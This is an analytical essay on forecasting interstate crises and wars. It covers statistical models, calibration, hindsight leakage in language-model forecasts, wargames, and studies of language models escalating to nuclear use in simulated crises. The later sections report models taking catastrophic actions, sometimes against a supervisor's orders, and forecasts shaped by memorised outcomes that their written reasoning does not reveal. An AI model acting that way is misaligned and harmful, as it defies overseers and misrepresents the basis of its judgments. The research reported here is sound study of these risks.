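Chen and colleagues tried to forecast the start of ICB crises one month ahead. Each row of their data covers a pair of states in one month between 1995 and 2017, excluding pairs with no dealings recorded in a news-based dataset. The inputs include military spending, economic output, votes at the United Nations, type of government, distance, and counts of friendly and hostile acts. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the rows by a series of yes-or-no questions. They set the threshold for predicting a crisis to give the best combined rate of correctly identifying crises and peaceful months.

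| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis began | 42 | 0 |
| No crisis began | 45 | 1,090,305 |

On the data used to fit it, the model flagged every crisis, and 48 percent of its alarms were right. That would be a remarkable result in a real forecast, since only one row in about 26,000 contained the start of a crisis. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on data from 1991–2007 and tested it on 2008–2015, it did worse, though they don't give figures.

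The share of correct answers is almost useless for judging these forecasts. The random forest was right in 99.996 percent of rows, but it made 45 mistakes, and a forecaster who never predicted a crisis would have made 42.

Even the good result on the fitted data may partly reflect hindsight. The most important inputs were how often each state got into crises and how many hostile acts had accumulated between the two states. Chen and colleagues counted each state's crises over the full period from 1995 to 2017. The count in a row for 1996 therefore includes crises from 2010 and the crisis the model has to predict. A fair count would include only crises that had already happened.

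They also fitted a model that separately estimates which pairs of states are at risk of a crisis at all and how soon one comes for those that are. A state's overall involvement in crises was again the strongest predictor of which pairs were at risk. Domestic politics was more useful for predicting timing, while measures of rising and declining power mostly did poorly. When at least one of the two governments was relatively authoritarian, hostile and friendly acts all became significant predictors of timing. This fits their argument about leaders who would be punished for conceding, but the result also comes from the data used to fit the model.

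### What an alarm is worth

Forecasts of interstate disputes have had some success on later data. Gleditsch and Ward (2013), in *Forecasting is Difficult, Especially about the Future*, found that forecasts improved when they included the issues that states were quarreling over and attempts to manage those quarrels. According to Chen and colleagues, 44 (35 percent) of the 125 cases that this model rated as high-risk became disputes.

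Chen and colleagues see the 65 percent of warnings that no dispute followed as a serious weakness. Whether they are right depends on the probabilities the model gave, and counting every such warning as a false alarm ignores those probabilities. If the model gave each of the 125 cases about a 35 percent chance of a dispute, the 44 disputes that occurred are almost exactly the number it predicted, but if it gave each an 80 percent chance, it was badly overconfident.

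In *A Bayesian Forecasting Model of International Conflict*, Williford and Atkinson (2020) report their results in enough detail to check. They fitted a logistic regression to pairs of states in the Western Hemisphere up to 1989, then tested it on 3,900 rows from 1990 to 2001, each covering one pair in one year. A new dispute began in 33 of those rows. The model caught 27 of the 33 and raised 325 false alarms. The 33 are not all separate events, because at least four come from a single dispute over Haiti in 1993.

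The usual summary of such a test is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen dispute gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen peaceful case. Here it was 94 percent. But there were 117 peaceful cases for every dispute, so most alarms are false even when the ranking is good. To catch 90 percent of the disputes, the model would have to flag about a fifth of the peaceful cases, or some 770.

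The model's probabilities were much less accurate than its ranking. It gave 352 cases at least a 50 percent chance of becoming disputes, so at least 176 should have done so if the forecasts were accurate, but only 27 did. Williford and Atkinson's own counts show that forecasts above 30 percent were too high, although they interpret their calibration plot as showing that these forecasts were too low. The cause is probably the training data, which they had balanced to contain equal numbers of disputes and peaceful cases. King and Zeng's adjustment to the odds would correct most of this error without changing which cases rank highest.

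Comparing the Brier score with the right baseline reveals this kind of error. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Williford and Atkinson's score of 0.11 is worse than the 0.008 they would have got by giving every case the average risk of 0.85 percent.

Williford and Atkinson prefer false alarms to missed disputes. That seems right if a warning leads to a quiet visit by a mediator, but less attractive if it leads a government to mobilize.

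Civil wars have different causes from interstate crises, and there is more data on them, but they show how a well-known model can fail on later cases. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) used Fearon and David Laitin's model of civil war, whose data end in 1999, to forecast 2000–2009. With an alarm threshold of 10 percent, the model predicted 15 of 40 new wars and raised 245 false alarms. With a threshold of 50 percent, it raised no false alarms but predicted only two of the wars. Its Brier score of 0.03 is about the same as the score from forecasting 3 percent every time.

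| | Interstate crises | Interstate disputes, Western Hemisphere | Civil wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested on | The data used for fitting, 1995–2017 | Later data, 1990–2001 | Later data, 2000–2009 |
| Events | 42 | 33 | 40 |
| Caught | 42 | 27 | 15 |
| False alarms | 45 | 325 | 245 |
| Alarms that were right | 48% | 8% | 6% |

Many of the variables in the civil war model were statistically significant. *The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) compared significance with predictive power in two of the most influential models of civil war and concluded that significance can be a very misleading guide to what will happen. For example, if war follows 50 of 50,000 cases without some feature and 100 of 50,000 cases with it, the difference is far too large to be chance, but 998 in 1,000 cases with the feature stay peaceful. A model using only that feature would have an AUC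 of 58 percent, where 50 percent is no better than a coin toss.

Gartzke's argument that bargaining hides the causes of war gives a reason to expect such disappointments. Gleditsch (2017), in *Ornithology and varieties of conflict*, replies to pessimists in general that too much attention to surprising "black swans" distracts from the more frequent regularities in conflict. The dispute forecasts partly support him. When Williford and Atkinson's model raised an alarm, a dispute was about nine times as likely as average. Such an alarm could help a foreign ministry decide which of several hundred relationships to watch, but it would help much less in deciding what to do once a crisis has started.

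### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests concern fighting within countries. *The Currents of Conflict* reports an AUC of 93 percent for forecasts up to 36 months ahead in grid squares across Africa. Its model outperforms a comparable part of ViEWS, an established forecasting system, but has an average precision of 27 percent. Average precision summarizes the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more events, so it drops sharply when events are rare and false alarms are common.

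Researchers have also tested language models, and the older ones did poorly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), GPT-4 predicted whether a country's next month would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace. It was right 41 percent of the time for Israel and 47 percent for Iran, and giving it retrieved evidence lowered these figures to 38 and 34 percent. Its accuracy was highest for Sudan, at 75 percent, but its average hit rate across the four outcomes there was 25 percent, the same as a forecaster would get by predicting one outcome every month.

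*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) found opposite errors in two models. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little coverage, although it occurred in only 53. GPT-4o predicted none of the escalations in four heavily covered countries.

On broader sets of world events, language models have come closer to expert forecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) collects Brier scores, where lower is better, from earlier papers that used ForecastBench, a test on current questions. The best language model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when it could see a crowd's forecast, compared with 0.096 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Much stronger models have come out since and may have closed the gap. None of these scores is specific to interstate crises.

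### Does the past resemble the future?

A model that does worse after the split date may have fitted noise, or the causes of war may have changed. Testing the model on crises held back at random from the earlier period helps distinguish these explanations. If it does well on those crises but badly on later ones, something has probably changed, either in the world or in how crises were coded. If it does badly on both, overfitting is the more likely fault.

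Jenke and Gelpi (2017), in *Theme and Variations*, used out-of-sample tests to examine whether one model of war could cover the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They concluded that the causes of war had changed substantially between eras, and advised particular care in applying Cold War findings to other periods. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the results, different sets of variables best explain the onset of war before the First World War, between the world wars and after 1945. The ICB data combine crises from the last two periods in one list.

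Some patterns last longer than others. Williford and Atkinson's model ranked post-Cold War disputes at least as well as the disputes it was trained on. Its strongest predictor was the number of earlier disputes between the same two states. Old rivals probably remain more likely than other states to clash, even when their reasons for clashing change.

A modeler can compromise by giving older crises less weight. If a crisis's weight halved with every twenty years of age, and the 512 crises were spread evenly over time, the effective sample size would fall to about 270, before any correction for repeated rivals. A shorter half-life would make the sample more relevant but reduce its effective size further.

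#### Has war declined?

A broader question is whether war itself has become less likely. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the long run, citing the absence of war between great powers in recent decades. He credited trade, democracy and changed attitudes, among other causes. If he is right, a model trained on the years between the world wars will overestimate today's risk of war.

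Aaron Clauset, who ran the simulations described earlier, calculated in 2018 that the postwar "long peace" would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller compared how often states used force with how many opportunities they had to do so, and found no steady decline. By his measure, the use of force became more common during the Cold War and fell only after it ended.

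A simple calculation shows why the wait is so long. If large wars begin at random, once every T years on average, the chance of seeing none for t years is

e^(−t/T)

This drops below 5 percent only when t is about three times T. For wars that come every 30 years, 90 years of peace would be enough. The two centuries after Napoleon had two world wars, or about one a century, so equally strong evidence about world wars would take 300 years without one.

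Pinker's defenders can fairly answer that a test this weak would miss a real decline, so the lack of a significant trend doesn't show that the risk is unchanged. Clauset acknowledged that his result does not rule out the proposed causes of peace. A modeler would do better to produce forecasts both with and without a decline in risk than to choose one assumption because the data don't refute it.

Even a real fall in the number of wars might barely reduce expected deaths. In Clauset's fit to past wars, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold range of war sizes therefore contributes about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it, up to the limit set by the world's population. Because the largest wars account for most of the expected deaths, preventing half of all small wars would hardly change the total.

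A score that counts wars gives a border war and a world war equal weight, so a model can score well while missing the wars that cause most of the deaths. Weighting wars by deaths would correct this, but the score would then depend almost entirely on whether the test period happened to include a huge war.

### Testing on the crises of 2025 and 2026

The ICB data end in 2021, so later crises could provide a fresh test. On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on May 7, and the two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on May 10.

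Whether a model forecast this crisis correctly depends on when it made the forecast and how the outcome is defined. On April 21 it would have had to forecast whether a crisis would begin, on April 23 whether India would strike, and on May 8 whether the fighting would spread. Both states used force, so a forecast of a militarized dispute would have been right. But the fighting was not a war by the Correlates of War Project's usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths. Someone who chose between these definitions on May 11, when the outcome was known, could make almost any forecast look good.

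Advice written in words also leaves room for interpretation. Beardsley and colleagues concluded from crises up to 2019 that adversaries are more likely to answer violence with violence when the stakes are low. To test this on the May 2025 crisis over Kashmir, someone would have had to decide in April whether the stakes were low, because either answer is easy to defend once the outcome is known.

Limiting the inputs to what was known at the time is hard even for recent crises, because data on many standard variables are published years late. The trade figures available to Chen and colleagues ended in 2014, so a model that relied on them could not have run in 2025 without guessed values for the years since.

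One crisis is weak evidence in any case. Suppose one model had given a 5 percent chance of war and another 20 percent, and no war followed. The first model gains a little credit, because the outcome was 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, times as likely under its forecast. More crises help, but slowly. If the true risk in every crisis is 5 percent, the number needed for Brier scores to separate a correct forecaster from one who is always off by d is roughly

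n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 × 0.95 / d² ≈ 1.5/d²

If the true rate is 5 percent, a forecaster who always says 30 percent is off by 0.25, and detecting the error would take about 24 crises. The ICB list averages about five crises a year, so that is about five years of data. A forecaster who always says 10 percent is off by only 0.05, and detecting that error would take about 600 crises, or 120 years. Events in a test can be even scarcer than these figures suggest. *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the blog Predictive Heuristics, describes civil war forecasts for a test period in which only four wars began, none of which had an especially high forecast.

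#### The war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026, after the training data for the leading language models of the time ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) used it to study how models reason about a war in progress. The researchers picked 11 moments between February 27 and March 6 and gave the models news published before each one, from 158 articles at the first to 1,787 at the last. The models then answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, such as whether Iran would retaliate, and gave a probability for each.

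On the eve of the war, most of the models concluded that the confrontation had moved beyond ordinary threats, but they differed on the talks under way in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave weight to reports of progress and assigned a higher chance to sanctions and diplomacy taking priority over force, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 concluded that the military buildup had gone too far for that. Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics with many actors. They did not want the study treated as a benchmark, partly because a longer window could turn some answers from no to yes. They gave each question at least a week to resolve.

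Even this careful design leaves room for hindsight. Li and colleagues chose the 11 moments partly by asking five people in the region which events they remembered most vividly, and people remember moments that turned out to matter. One question for February 27 mentions the announcement of "Operation Epic Fury", which reveals that a military operation is coming. An answer quoted for February 28 discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's own timeline dates to March 3. Either the quotation belongs to a later moment or later news got into the material collected for February 28. News sites often update a page while keeping its original date, so filtering by date may not keep later news out.

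*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes both kinds of leak. Search tools that restrict results by date can still select pages in ways that reflect later events. Questions can also reveal the answer if their writers knew what happened. For example, a question about how Pakistan will respond to Indian strikes reveals that India will strike. The proposed remedy is to keep only questions that a tester could have settled whichever way events had gone. Writing the questions before the events is safer.

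All 42 questions also concern one war. A single error about how determined Iran was could make a dozen of the models' answers wrong, so the test is closer to one independent case than to 42.

### Models that have read the ending

A language model has a much greater advantage on older crises because it was trained on text that describes how they ended. That text includes many accounts of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which ended without war. If a tester asks the model to estimate the risk of war as of October 20, a low estimate may come from good judgment or from memory of the outcome.

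Telling a model to ignore what it knows about events after a certain date only partly removes the advantage of hindsight. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. They compared events that the models could have read about in training with events after every model's cutoff. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap in scores overall, but only 33 percent in politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavily reported events are harder for models to ignore. Even when the models wrote out their reasoning, their forecasts still seemed to benefit from knowing later events, although about 98 percent of the reasoning did not refer to them.

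A faint memory is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the leak as a pull toward the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 20 percent chance of a war that did break out. Its squared error would be 0.8², or 0.64. If memory moves the forecast halfway toward the outcome, the forecast becomes 60 percent and the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.16. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way toward the outcome removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error, so even a w of 0.3 removes 51 percent.

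Leakage improves a model's score most on surprising events that many people wrote about, such as North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Unexpected wars like this are the ones a government would most want a model to foresee. Leakage barely improves the score when a crisis ends quietly and a forecast made without leakage would have given a 5 percent chance of war, because that forecast has almost no error to remove.

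Testers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is inconclusive, because a model can fail it without leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions resolved after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by enough to fail the check. A model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even if nothing has leaked.

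They propose two ways to measure the leak: looking for a sudden jump in errors at the cutoff, on the assumption that errors would otherwise grow gradually, and comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. Li and colleagues made a rough comparison of the second kind in their study of simulated ignorance. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had training text from that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, which did not, scored 0.204 (lower is better). The two did about equally well on later questions. Much of the difference probably comes from leaked outcomes, although DeepSeek also had more recent background news.

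Neither method helps much with the ICB list. The list ends in 2021, years before the training cutoffs of today's leading models, so none of its 512 crises happened after those cutoffs. A model trained only on text from before 1962 would not have seen how the Cuban missile crisis ended, but it would be too different from a modern model to stand in for one. *Agentic Trading* describes some tests of trading programs that withhold names and dates. That may work for an obscure company, but a story about missiles on an island near a superpower is still easy to recognize, and removing more detail would take out the facts an adviser needs.

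That leaves crises after the model's cutoff, and about five occur each year. Detecting even a gross error would take around 24 crises, or about five years, and developers replace their models long before then.

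## Adding wargames and language models

Real crises are too rare to test a model quickly, but researchers can stage simulated ones at any time. They can repeat the same confrontation a hundred times, change one feature while holding the rest fixed, and let players order the air strike that Kennedy rejected. The drawback is that players' bad choices have no real consequences, and there is no real outcome to check the simulation against.

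Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming program at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. Researchers now run crisis games in which language models replace the human players. Games with human players have a longer history, and researchers have some evidence about whether those players behave as leaders do.

### Experiments with human players

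Wargames suit events that are rare or hard to observe, as Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2022). One such event is a computer attack on the system that controls a country's nuclear weapons. Many scholars expect a government that fears such an attack to be tempted to launch first, while it still can. Researchers can't test this with the historical record, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), used wargames with 580 players in 115 teams.

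Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers randomly assigned some teams to learn that they had a secret way to disable the neighbor's nuclear command system, some to learn that the neighbor could do this to them, some to learn both, and some to learn neither.

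No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 percent did, and all of them had the secret weapon. Among teams with the weapon, 21 percent of those that were not vulnerable themselves used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that were. Vulnerability made many players more careful, while confidence in their own secret weapon seems to have made teams bolder.

Random assignment solves the problem that made past strikes and blockades so hard to compare, because whether a team had the secret weapon was unrelated to anything else about its situation. The sample was also large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the results. If half the teams had the secret weapon, about nine of the 57 teams with it used nuclear weapons, and none of the 57 without it did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand.

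The teams had no live opponent, and the second scenario began the same way whatever they had done in the first. This kept the games comparable, but it left out an important part of a crisis, the exchange of moves in which one side may take the other's precautions as provocation.

### Do players behave as leaders do?

During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played crisis games developed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) repeats the remark in a review of *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018), which provides the fullest evidence on how senior officials play. Pauly read the records of 26 American wargames held between 1958 and 1972. The players held back from nuclear attacks, citing fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack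 of a military need in nine, damage to reputation in eight and ethics in only three.

The officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s, so a game with students is a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave. Officials may not behave in a game as they would in office either, since they know that nothing will happen if they are wrong. This could make them reckless, or it could spare them the fear and exhaustion that push real leaders into mistakes.

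The historical record is too small to show whether the wargame players are as cautious as real leaders or far more reckless. Twenty crises between nuclear-armed states have passed without a nuclear exchange. If each had carried a 9 percent risk, the rate of nuclear use in the second cyber scenario, the chance of no exchange in all twenty would still be 0.91²⁰, or about 15 percent.

The design of a game can matter as much as who plays it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares two versions of a "Cold War Game" that rival divisions of the RAND Corporation built in the 1950s. The mathematicians' version was abstract, and its players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and then a third player, representing an invented Middle East, occupied both countries. The social scientists' version had detailed, realistic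 scenarios, and its players never used nuclear weapons. One participant recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized.

The article credits realism, which it says made players feel the seriousness of their decisions. That may well be right, but the two games also differed in their rules, designers and players, and we can't separate these causes with only two games.

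The rate of nuclear use across a set of games also depends partly on which crises the designers imagined. Ludvik points out that Pauly's appendix describes one game only as a "Poland crisis". If the scenario resembled Hungary in 1956, when NATO stood aside, it is hardly surprising that nobody used nuclear weapons. Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. The designers of an expert game about a US–China nuclear crisis (The Republic of Agora, 2024) ran it 15 times to study which military pressures led players toward nuclear use, a question that 15 games can help answer. They did not try to estimate how likely nuclear use was.

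### The case for a model that already knows about people

The small-sample arithmetic is based on a model whose only information is the crises in its training data. No human adviser has so little to draw on. Kennedy's advisers had never dealt with Soviet missiles in Cuba, but they could manage with few precedents because they had decades of other experience. They knew how leaders respond to public humiliation, how armies behave once a plan is in motion and what Moscow had done over Berlin.

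A language model gets something similar from text. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of writing about people, politics and war before they give it any coded crises. Because the model has already learned what an ultimatum is and why a dictator might fear his own army, they need the five hundred crises only to correct its predictions. The model can also reason about options that leaders never took, as an expert can estimate the effects of an air strike from knowledge of air forces and Soviet commanders.

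This is the best answer to the objection that five hundred crises are too few, and some evidence supports it. Language models have forecast broad sets of world events almost as well as expert forecasters. They also predict their opponents' moves fairly well in simulated crises.

Statistically, though, the text serves as an informative prior, and twenty nuclear crises are too few to change it much. The model's advice about such crises will therefore come mostly from the text, and the quality of that advice depends on what people have written.

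### What people write about crises

People write about crises after they end, and they write most about those that ended badly. Suppose 5 percent of crises lead to war, and each of those attracts k times as many pages as a peaceful one. The share of all pages that describe crises ending in war is

0.05k / (0.95 + 0.05k)

which is 72 percent when k is 50. A reader who judged the danger by counting pages would conclude that most crises end in war. King and Zeng's correction for samples with too many wars would repair the estimate if somebody knew k, but nobody does. Historians also know how the story ended, so the warnings that came true fill their books and the equally loud warnings that came to nothing tend to drop out. Wars then look more predictable than they were.

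*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) adds that the classic works on nuclear strategy analyze threats and resolve, while much less has been written about how to stop a nuclear war after limited use or how to tolerate defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires adversaries to believe their threats. Officials mostly express their doubts in private, where developers cannot collect them.

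It is therefore plausible that training text makes models more likely to escalate, but this remains a hypothesis. Panda and Reddie acknowledge that reasoning about how models weigh such material is uncertain. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text with fewer wars and threats, and compare their advice. Existing experiments are less direct, but if the hypothesis is right, they should show models escalating more readily than people do on many kinds of question, especially when developers have done little to change what the model learned from raw text.

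### The experiments of 2024 and 2025

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, from three starting situations. All five escalated in hard-to-predict patterns, and countries used nuclear weapons in a few games. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper describes a 2025 study in which 12 newer models also took catastrophic actions, sometimes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not help.

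GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one of the five models that had not been refined with human feedback, a process in which people score a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more common. It may have escalated more because raw text tilts models toward conflict, or simply because a model without such training follows instructions poorly and chooses more erratically.

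Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models, each of which simulated whole teams. An American carrier group faced a swarm of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and by the second round an American autonomous weapon had misfired and killed some of the boats' crews. Of the 21 possible actions across the two rounds, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

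That comparison is imprecise. With 48 human teams, the estimate for an action that half of them chose has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so a model could differ considerably from the experts without the test detecting it. The clear differences went in both directions. All three models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but the two newer ones were also more likely to use the autonomous weapon for targeting.

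When Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a simulated team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, the team's choices did not change significantly. The simulated discussions were short and had almost no disagreement. For a learned policy, this failure is more serious than a little extra aggression, because a simulator that gives pacifists and sociopaths nearly the same moves can't show whether firmness works differently on expansionist and frightened adversaries.

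These models are old, and later ones may be better at playing a character. An earlier benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, tested seven models on 400 scenarios. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that benchmark, and that models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or Britain.

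Elbaum and Panter thought such findings had caused too much alarm, because users can easily change a model's behavior. They reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game ten times per condition, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and added fewer than 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions.

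| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Request to plan for unintended reactions | 28% |
| Request to consider de-escalation | 57% |

With the last of these changes, countries no longer took any nuclear actions. They still escalated over the 14 days, but the score on the final day was about 40 percent lower than without the change.

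The summary of research had very little effect, although it contained the kind of material that Panda and Reddie think is scarce in the training text. At least in this model, a lack of knowledge about escalation seems to have been a smaller problem than the lack of any instruction to use such knowledge. This is some evidence against the text hypothesis.

It is less clear that the lower scores represent better judgment. The scale runs from −2 for actions such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike, and Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether a country achieved its aims. A model that repeatedly disarmed would score well even if its country achieved none of them. They have shown that a user can get less escalation by asking for it, which is useful, but another user could just as easily get more.

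### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them.

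| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games that crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games that reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won when there was no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won when there was a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times. Kennedy and Khrushchev, by contrast, each conceded something in October 1962.

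News coverage made the results sound simpler than they were. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a statement from Payne's own university, King's College London, gave the same figure for threats. Payne uses it for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and Panda and Reddie also give 95 percent for tactical use.

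The percentages in the table mean that 32 of the 42 sides crossed the threshold for tactical use, so at least one side crossed it in at least 16 of the 21 games. This count may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because Payne's ladder ranks the threat of a strategic strike above actual tactical use. A model that jumped straight to the threat would apparently cross the lower threshold without using a weapon.

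The design also pushed the games toward escalation. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being replaced, by "accident", with one that was one to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could never make an action milder. The post counts 46 accidents, about 7 percent of all choices, spread across 86 percent of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war. Two of the three all-out wars resulted from accidents that made GPT-5.2's actions more severe. Payne reports this, but also cites GPT-5.2's record as evidence that the model was willing to go that far.

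Every game also ended with a winner, so a bargain like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis had no obvious place. Human players in the RAND mathematicians' abstract game were quick to use hydrogen bombs too, which suggests that the format may account for part of the models' apparent tendency to escalate.

The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and some predicted more of it just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. A deadline also changes the strategic situation, and a human leader facing defeat by a fixed date might gamble too.

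Panda and Reddie's main objection is that such games provide data on language models, not on the people who would run a nuclear crisis. They don't dispute that the data are interesting, and Payne describes his subject as machine psychology. But adding the 21 games to a training set as extra crises would treat the behavior of three models as evidence about governments. For instance, Payne found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, but this is weak evidence for the spiral model because the three models never concede.

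### The same question in other words

The results differ when models are asked for one-off advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 151 scenarios, written partly from situations in the International Crisis Behavior and militarized dispute data. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The benchmark varied the country and the wording and ran every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

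Less than 2 percent of each model's answers on escalation recommended nuclear use. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers. When the question was whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, almost every answer was no. Text that simply pushed models toward conflict would probably not produce these results. The difference between these results and those of Payne's games suggests that models behave differently as advisers than as contestants, although the two studies used mostly different models.

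The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and on 24 percent, some runs recommended a nuclear option while others did not. Full agreement can be this rare even when a model is fairly consistent, since a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give it in all five runs on only 44 percent of prompts. But an official who asks once cannot tell whether the answer is the usual one.

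Changing the country being advised affected the models' recommendations more than adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike did. Models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different doctrines and a good adviser should take them into account. But recommendations for the United States were among the most aggressive in the earlier CSIS benchmark, while in this one it received the fewest nuclear recommendations. The two benchmarks used different questions and models, but the historical record was the same for both.

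Language is a cleaner test, because translating a question leaves the crisis exactly as it was. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise Alpha, the only nuclear power in an imaginary contest, on its final move. A nuclear strike would guarantee victory with no possible retaliation, and the prompt never mentioned civilians or ethics. Touchent put the question 30 times in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched at these rates:

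| Alpha's position | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The two other Claude models also launched less often in Japanese, as did Gemini Pro 3.1 when Alpha was winning. The other five models launched in most cases whatever the language.

Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning. With Alpha winning and the question in English, Claude Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons is full of words for their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese brings in these associations. In the English answers, too, the model launched in 1 of 13 cases when its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of 17 when it didn't.

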